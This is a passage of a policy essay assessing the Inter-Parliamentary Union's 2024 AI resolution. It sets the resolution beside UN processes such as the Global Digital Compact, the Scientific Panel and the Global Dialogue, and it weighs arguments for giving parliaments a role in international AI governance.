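Romania had also taken the aim from the Compact, whose stated goal is an "inclusive, open, sustainable, fair, safe and secure digital future for all". Romania dropped "safe" and added "free", and both changes remain in the IPU text.

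The edit removed the Compact's name and the endorsement that Romania's paragraph would have given it. The final text only lists the "initiatives" among matters relevant to informed debate. "Ongoing" is also an odd word for an agreement that governments had finished less than a month earlier. Without the name, a member of parliament who reads the resolution today cannot tell where the approach comes from or look up what it involves.

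The committee treated another Romanian proposal the same way. Romania wanted the IPU to explore parliamentary input to "the future Global Dialogue on AI Governance" and other UN processes. Paragraph 24 refers instead to "AI-related processes at multilateral organizations". The change allows the IPU to approach bodies outside the UN, but it drops the mention of the one forum that governments had just agreed to create. Switzerland's proposal to name the UN's Internet Governance Forum, which already had a parliamentary track, also failed.

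The committee probably left out the Compact's name because it had decided to name no AI text at all, which would also explain why resolutions 78/265 and 78/311 are missing. A dispute over the Pact may also have led the committee to avoid naming the Compact, but it would not explain the other two omissions. Russia, with support from Iran, Nicaragua and a few other countries, had tried to amend the Pact on the day it was adopted, and the General Assembly voted 143 to 7 not to consider the amendment. The parliaments of Russia, Iran and Nicaragua then submitted amendments to the IPU draft.

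### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The Compact left the details of the two institutions to later negotiation. The General Assembly settled them on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). It again adopted the text without a vote and again limited it to non-military AI.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. The Panel must publish one summary report a year that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel can describe a danger but not tell governments how to respond.

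The Global Dialogue is an annual meeting of governments and other interested parties that lasts up to two days and alternates between Geneva and New York. Its two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary. The resolution does not require participants to negotiate a joint text.

The Panel released its Preliminary Report on 1 July 2026. The Panel's co-chairs are Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate, and Yoshua Bengio, who spoke first at the IPU's drafting workshops. According to the United Nations (2026), Bengio said at the launch that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either by itself or through malicious users.

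The report also gives figures relevant to the IPU's concern about the Global South. The United States holds roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15%, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. All other countries together hold about 10%. The length of software tasks that AI agents can handle is doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies, saying this would politicize the Panel's evidence.

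The first Dialogue followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. It drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Participants called for more investment in computing power, data and skills, and for the protection of human rights and children. At the meeting, Secretary-General António Guterres announced a Global Fund for AI, a child safety pledge and two other initiatives. Their future will depend partly on his successor, since he is stepping down after a decade in office.

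Tanner and colleagues report that, at a meeting of AI policy specialists later that month, some participants saw the Dialogue as the first real chance for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract. The United States took part only at working level, and its speaker emphasized adoption and economic growth.

There was a clearer division in the consultations before the Dialogue, where only governments ranked capacity-building first and most other groups ranked safety first. The IPU resolution is closer to the governments' position, since its first three operative paragraphs all deal with inequalities between countries and it never mentions safety. This counts against the idea that parliaments contribute a different perspective from governments, although a single resolution is weak evidence.

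The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, and the Panel's first comprehensive report is due the same year. The Dialogue's co-chairs must also hold talks among governments to agree "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance. The results will feed into a review of the Compact at the General Assembly session that starts in September 2027, where governments may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. These talks are the closest the UN process comes to negotiating AI rules, and the resolution reserves them for governments, with "contributions from other stakeholders" taken into account.

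### Why governments' texts carry more weight

Like the IPU resolution, the UN and UNESCO texts are not binding. The main difference is that governments agreed to them, while parliamentary delegations agreed to the resolution. A government that joins a consensus at the UN has made a statement about its own conduct, and it controls the ministries, regulators and diplomats who can act on it. A parliamentary delegation in Geneva cannot commit its government and may not even speak for the majority in its own parliament.

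The UN and UNESCO also have more means of following up than the IPU. UNESCO has its assessments and reporting cycle. Within two years, the UN turned two commitments in the Compact into a panel and an annual meeting. In resolution 79/325, the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support both with help from across the UN system. The IPU has a secretariat too, but its follow-up on the AI resolution has so far been mainly debates, surveys and a further motion.

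The UN's advantage has limits. Resolution 79/325 provides for the Secretary-General's support only "within existing resources" and relies on voluntary donations to help delegates from developing countries attend. Governments also cannot carry out everything they agreed to on their own. Resolution 78/265 encourages states to develop domestic "regulatory and governance approaches and frameworks", and in most countries a binding framework needs an act of parliament. None of the three General Assembly resolutions mentions parliaments, although 78/265 and 78/311 list companies, civil society, the media, universities and technical communities among those who should help.

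## The case for a separate parliamentary voice

In March 2024, months before the Assembly adopted the IPU resolution, Rempel Garner and Lugangira sent a written submission on the IPU's behalf to the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, asking for parliaments to have a larger role.

### The argument

According to the co-Rapporteurs' memorandum for the IPU, the submission argued as follows:

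1. Parliaments make laws and oversee governments, so they are the bridge between international principles and people's lives.
2. Governments too often negotiate "without due consultation with the legislative branch".
3. As a result, countries fail to implement what their governments agreed.
4. The UN body should therefore insist on a role for parliaments at international, regional and national level.

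The first step is sound for any promise that needs a law or a budget, such as a ban or a new regulator. The second is plausible, but the memorandum gives no examples. The third is weaker, because a promise can fail even if the legislature has heard of it: nobody may fund it, companies may resist it, or the wording may be too vague to implement.

The last step goes further than the others justify. If ministers don't consult their parliaments, the direct remedy is for them to do so at home, before they travel to New York or Geneva. Giving parliamentarians a place in the international talks needs a separate argument.

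Martin Chungong, the IPU's Secretary General until mid-2026, argued in *Discours de M. Martin Chungong, Secrétaire général de l'UIP* (2025) that although members of parliament are not technical experts, they make the laws and spend their working lives balancing competing interests. In *Democracy Cannot Be Automated* (2026), he added that AI policy involves trade-offs, such as innovation against safety, which healthy democracies debate openly. This argument is about legitimacy, so it would hold even if governments kept every promise they made, but it is harder to test than the claim about implementation.

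### What parliaments did in making the other texts

The European Parliament had more power over the EU AI Act than any parliament had over the other texts. As co-legislator, it could amend the Act, which could not pass without its agreement. The clearest protection for the marchers filmed by the interior ministry in the earlier example is the ban on software that infers political opinions from biometric data. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal did not include this ban. The Parliament added it to its negotiating position in June 2023, together with bans on indiscriminate scraping of facial images and on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Versions of all three are in the final Act.

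Governments won other points. The European Parliament had voted to ban real-time facial recognition in public places outright, but the EU AI Act lets police use it in certain cases.

The AI Act is still imperfect evidence for the IPU's argument. The European Parliament is a directly elected EU institution and only an Associate Member of the IPU. The EU's national parliaments could object that the proposal overstepped the EU's powers, but they had no vote on its content. Parliamentary involvement also did not guarantee prompt implementation, as the European Parliament and the governments jointly postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems in July 2026.

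At the Council of Europe, parliamentarians could advise but not decide. The organization's Parliamentary Assembly, whose members come from national parliaments, called for a binding instrument on AI in October 2020. A committee of government experts was already studying the idea, so the Assembly deserves only part of the credit for it. In April 2024, after negotiators had finished drafting the Framework Convention, the Assembly issued an opinion regretting that private companies would face weaker obligations than public authorities. Governments adopted the treaty a month later without removing that difference.

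National parliaments can still keep their countries out of the Convention by refusing to approve ratification, but they normally vote yes or no on a finished text. So far only the EU has completed ratification, with the European Parliament's approval. Governments usually decide when to put a treaty before parliament, so the lack of other ratifications does not mean that national parliaments have refused.

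Only governments vote at UNESCO and in the UN General Assembly. The UN's advisory body on AI was more open, and Chungong pointed out that two leading parliamentarians had sat on it. Its members served in a personal capacity and included Anna Christmann of the German Bundestag and Latifa Al-Abdulkarim of Saudi Arabia's Shura Council.

| Text | Part played by parliaments | Power over the wording | Visible effect |
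|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Parliament as co-legislator | Amendment and veto | Three new bans, including the one on inferring political opinions |
| Framework Convention | Opinion from the Parliamentary Assembly; ratification votes | Advice only; a ratification vote comes after the wording is final | No change on private companies |
| UNESCO Recommendation | No vote | None | None known |
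| UN resolutions and Global Digital Compact | No vote; two parliamentarians on an advisory body | None | None known |

Parliamentarians changed the rules when they had the power to block them, but when they could only advise, governments kept the provision that parliamentarians had criticized. These are only two cases, but they matter for the IPU because it has asked the UN for a chance to advise.

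### The request for access

Even that request is cautious. In paragraph 24 of the final text, which no longer names the Global Dialogue, the Assembly only invites the IPU to "explore modalities of providing a parliamentary input" to multilateral bodies. Switzerland proposed a stronger amendment, which was rejected. It called for stronger involvement of parliamentarians in AI policy dialogues and cited the parliamentary track of the UN's Internet Governance Forum as a working model.

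The resolution also leaves out the co-Rapporteurs' own complaint, since it does not ask governments to consult parliaments before negotiating or ask parliaments to insist on being consulted. None of the parliaments' proposals in the IPU's compilation of amendments did so either. Paragraph 24 justifies parliamentary input by parliaments' "crucial role" in achieving existing commitments, which treats their role as carrying out international commitments more than writing them.

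Governments had taken a similar view in September 2024, when they recognized in Action 55 of the Pact for the Future the importance of UN engagement with national parliaments, including in intergovernmental processes. IPU (2024) welcomed this as an enhanced role. But the passage refers to existing efforts to engage parliamentarians "to maintain support for the implementation" of UN agreements, and it does not promise them a part in drafting those agreements. The IPU has been a permanent observer at the UN since 2002, a status that carries no vote. The General Assembly did not mention parliaments when it settled the rules of the Global Dialogue eleven months after the Pact.

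At the Dialogue's launch in New York on 25 September 2025, Chungong asked for parliaments to be included and offered the IPU as a facilitator. One precedent he cited was the Internet Governance Forum's parliamentary track, which the IPU's committee had declined to name a year earlier.

Parliaments did not get seats of their own. The IPU's *Geneva AI Governance Week* (2026), a briefing note for parliaments, said that the Dialogue's high-level segment was for ministers and senior officials. It advised parliamentarians to coordinate with their governments "to seek inclusion". Access therefore depended on the same executives the co-Rapporteurs had accused of failing to consult, and was presumably hardest for opposition members to get. When the Dialogue opened, Secretary-General António Guterres said that "every country has a seat at the table", according to the UN. That is true if a government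 can speak for its whole country, but the IPU argues that governments often cannot.

The IPU instead co-hosted a side event on parliamentary oversight on 6 July 2026 with the UN Development Programme (UNDP) and the Commonwealth Parliamentary Association (CPA). The three also organized panels at two other Geneva meetings that week, one scheduled for half an hour and the other for an hour.

IPU (2026) described all this as bringing parliaments "into the heart of global AI talks", but the exchanges it reports are more modest. Participants heard about Jordan's set of legal instruments on AI, a proposal for an AI committee in Romania's parliament, and the British parliament's use of committees and expert advisers. Such exchanges may well help the legislators who take part. The IPU's account and the CPA's *Geneva AI Week reinforces the essential role of Parliaments* (2026) show that parliamentarians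 attended and spoke, but neither identifies a government that changed its position or a passage in the Dialogue's results that parliamentarians had suggested.

Influence could still appear later, since governments have yet to agree the "common understandings" that are due to feed into the Compact's review. One sign would be national delegations that include members of parliament, though a clause committing governments to consult their legislatures would be a much stronger sign.

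### From Kuala Lumpur to extreme risks

While the IPU was seeking access to the UN talks, parliamentarians were also developing their own positions. More than 200 parliamentarians and parliamentary staff from 65 countries met in Malaysia from 28 to 30 November 2025 and issued the IPU's *Kuala Lumpur Declaration* (2025). They wanted governments, companies and others to agree quickly on safety measures and on "red lines", meaning limits that AI must never cross.

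The Declaration puts safety first in a list of priorities for international cooperation, a change from the 2024 resolution, which does not use the word "safety". The Declaration also comes closer than the resolution to the co-Rapporteurs' complaint by calling on parliaments to hold governments accountable for advancing international cooperation.

The Declaration identifies no red lines, however, and none of its 13 recommendations uses the term. The nearest is the third, on national dialogues to define "shared values and ethical boundaries". Most of the others concern parliaments' own work, such as training, access to expertise, committees to scrutinize AI, and reviews of existing law. One fills a gap in the resolution by recommending that political parties agree on rules for AI in election campaigns, including rules on disinformation and simulated politicians.

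The participants also set deadlines, which the resolution had not done. Parliaments were to report progress by 1 June 2026, and the conference organizers were to publish a status report by 1 August. No such report seems to have appeared by early December. The latest publications on the IPU's *Artificial intelligence* page include a guide to children's rights and a brief on extreme risks, but no status report. The organizers may have received too few updates or fallen behind. Outsiders cannot yet tell how many parliaments have followed the recommendations.

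The best available figure comes from the April 2026 motion, in which an IPU committee noted that more than 60 parliaments had taken "significant action" on AI. Chungong had cited more than 50 in September 2025, and the IPU's *Global legislators call for AI guardrails* (2025) counted 57 countries that November. The number is rising, but it covers only about a third of the world's national parliaments. The definition is also broad, including specialized committees, inquiries and engagement in public consultations as well as new laws. The count does not show that the IPU resolution prompted any of this activity.

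In the same motion, the committee called on parliaments to carry out the Kuala Lumpur recommendations and take an active part in UN and other AI processes. The motion has less standing than the 2024 resolution because the full Assembly did not adopt it. The official record, IPU (2026), lists it among the committees' documents, not the Assembly's resolutions.

In autumn 2026 the IPU turned to the catastrophic risks that the resolution had left out. It published its brief on extreme risks and, on 29 September, an op-ed titled "AI urgently requires democratic leadership". It also organized a webinar on the parliamentary role in setting limits. The webinar's page, *Extreme risks from AI*, lists four main concerns: offensive cyber capabilities, help for non-experts in developing biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, and loss of human control over highly autonomous systems.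 The speakers included Lori Trahan, a member of the US House of Representatives, and Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament. Trahan's presence was notable because the US Congress had no part in the 2024 resolution.

The page also contains the IPU's best argument for parliamentary involvement. Scientists can estimate how likely a disaster is, but deciding how much risk to tolerate is "a judgement about what a society is willing to accept". That judgement belongs to elected representatives, and governments and companies may have reasons to accept more risk than the public would. But the brief, the op-ed and the webinar are the organization's own work, and its member parliaments have not adopted a common position on extreme risks. The IPU therefore cannot yet tell governments where parliaments think the limit should be.

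### Objections and replies

Governments already answer to parliaments, but on international agreements this accountability often comes too late. One objection to a separate parliamentary delegation is that, in a parliamentary system, a minister who negotiates at the UN normally has the support of an elected majority, so the delegation would either repeat the minister's position or give the opposition a second chance to attack it. But parliaments usually see a treaty only once its wording is fixed, and they may never vote on a non-binding text such as the Global Digital Compact, because there is nothing to ratify. This gap is serious because so many AI agreements are non-binding.

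Parliaments can influence international negotiations from home. Denmark's parliament, for example, has a committee that gives ministers a mandate before important EU negotiations, and other parliaments could do the same for UN talks on AI. The need for parliamentary influence therefore supports earlier scrutiny of governments more than a separate voice abroad.

The IPU's membership raises a different problem, since a parliament can join without free elections. In Saudi Arabia, for example, the king appoints every member of the Shura Council. Where a government controls its legislature, a parliamentary voice may only give that government a second say. Amendments proposed to the 2024 draft contain possible examples. Iran's and Russia's delegations proposed adding complaints about restrictions on AI technology, in line with their governments' positions, and Russia's also proposed deleting the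 paragraph on tools for tracing where online content comes from.

The UN also seats governments that nobody freely elected, and an IPU limited to democracies would lose its main advantage, its wide reach. These points are a good defence of the IPU as a place for parliaments to talk, but they do not support the larger claim, which Chungong made when governments adopted the Pact, that parliaments bring in "the voices of the people they represent". That is true of only some members, and the IPU has no way of separating them from the rest when it speaks for all.

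Lack of expertise is the objection that parliamentarians take most seriously. The IPU's concept note for its 2025 debate refers to "knowledge asymmetries" between lawmakers and developers, and the CPA reports that many parliaments, particularly in developing countries, lack the expertise to assess AI risks. Participants at Kuala Lumpur, according to the IPU, saw training, knowledge and cultural change as a greater constraint than money. Using AI has not solved the problem, and the IPU's *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026) cites preliminary survey data in which 88% of parliaments reported using it, while their governance and capacity struggled to keep pace.

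The UNDP's *Parliaments and Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, describes AI's speed and scale as "testing the capacity of all governance institutions". South Africa, for example, put a draft national AI policy out for public consultation in early 2026 but withdrew it after receiving comments that included claims that AI had written parts of it, according to the IPU's *Contrôle parlementaire en matière d'IA* (2026). Khusela Sangoni, who chairs the parliamentary committee that follows the policy, warned that parliaments cannot effectively regulate what they do not yet fully understand.

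Parliaments can also draw on outside expertise. Ireland's parliament set up a committee solely for AI in November 2024, with an initial mandate of two and a half years, and the committee relies heavily on an advisory council of academics. The committee published its first interim report in December 2025, with recommendations on regulators' capacity and skills gaps. Some parliaments have no such council, so the IPU and its partners have asked for international support.

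Parliamentarians are better placed to say what a red line should protect than to write the technical rule that enforces it. A legislator needs little technical knowledge to decide that no company should sell a system that helps people make biological weapons, but a great deal to decide which models to test for that ability and what result should stop a release.

The remaining objection is that the IPU cannot bind anyone. The Global Dialogue cannot either, and the IPU's members, unlike the Dialogue, can pass laws. But each parliament holds that power separately, and agreeing on a text in Geneva does not add to it. The IPU could make a stronger case without new authority by showing which parliaments had changed a law, a budget or a government's negotiating position because of the resolution. The status report due in August 2026 would have been a natural place to start.
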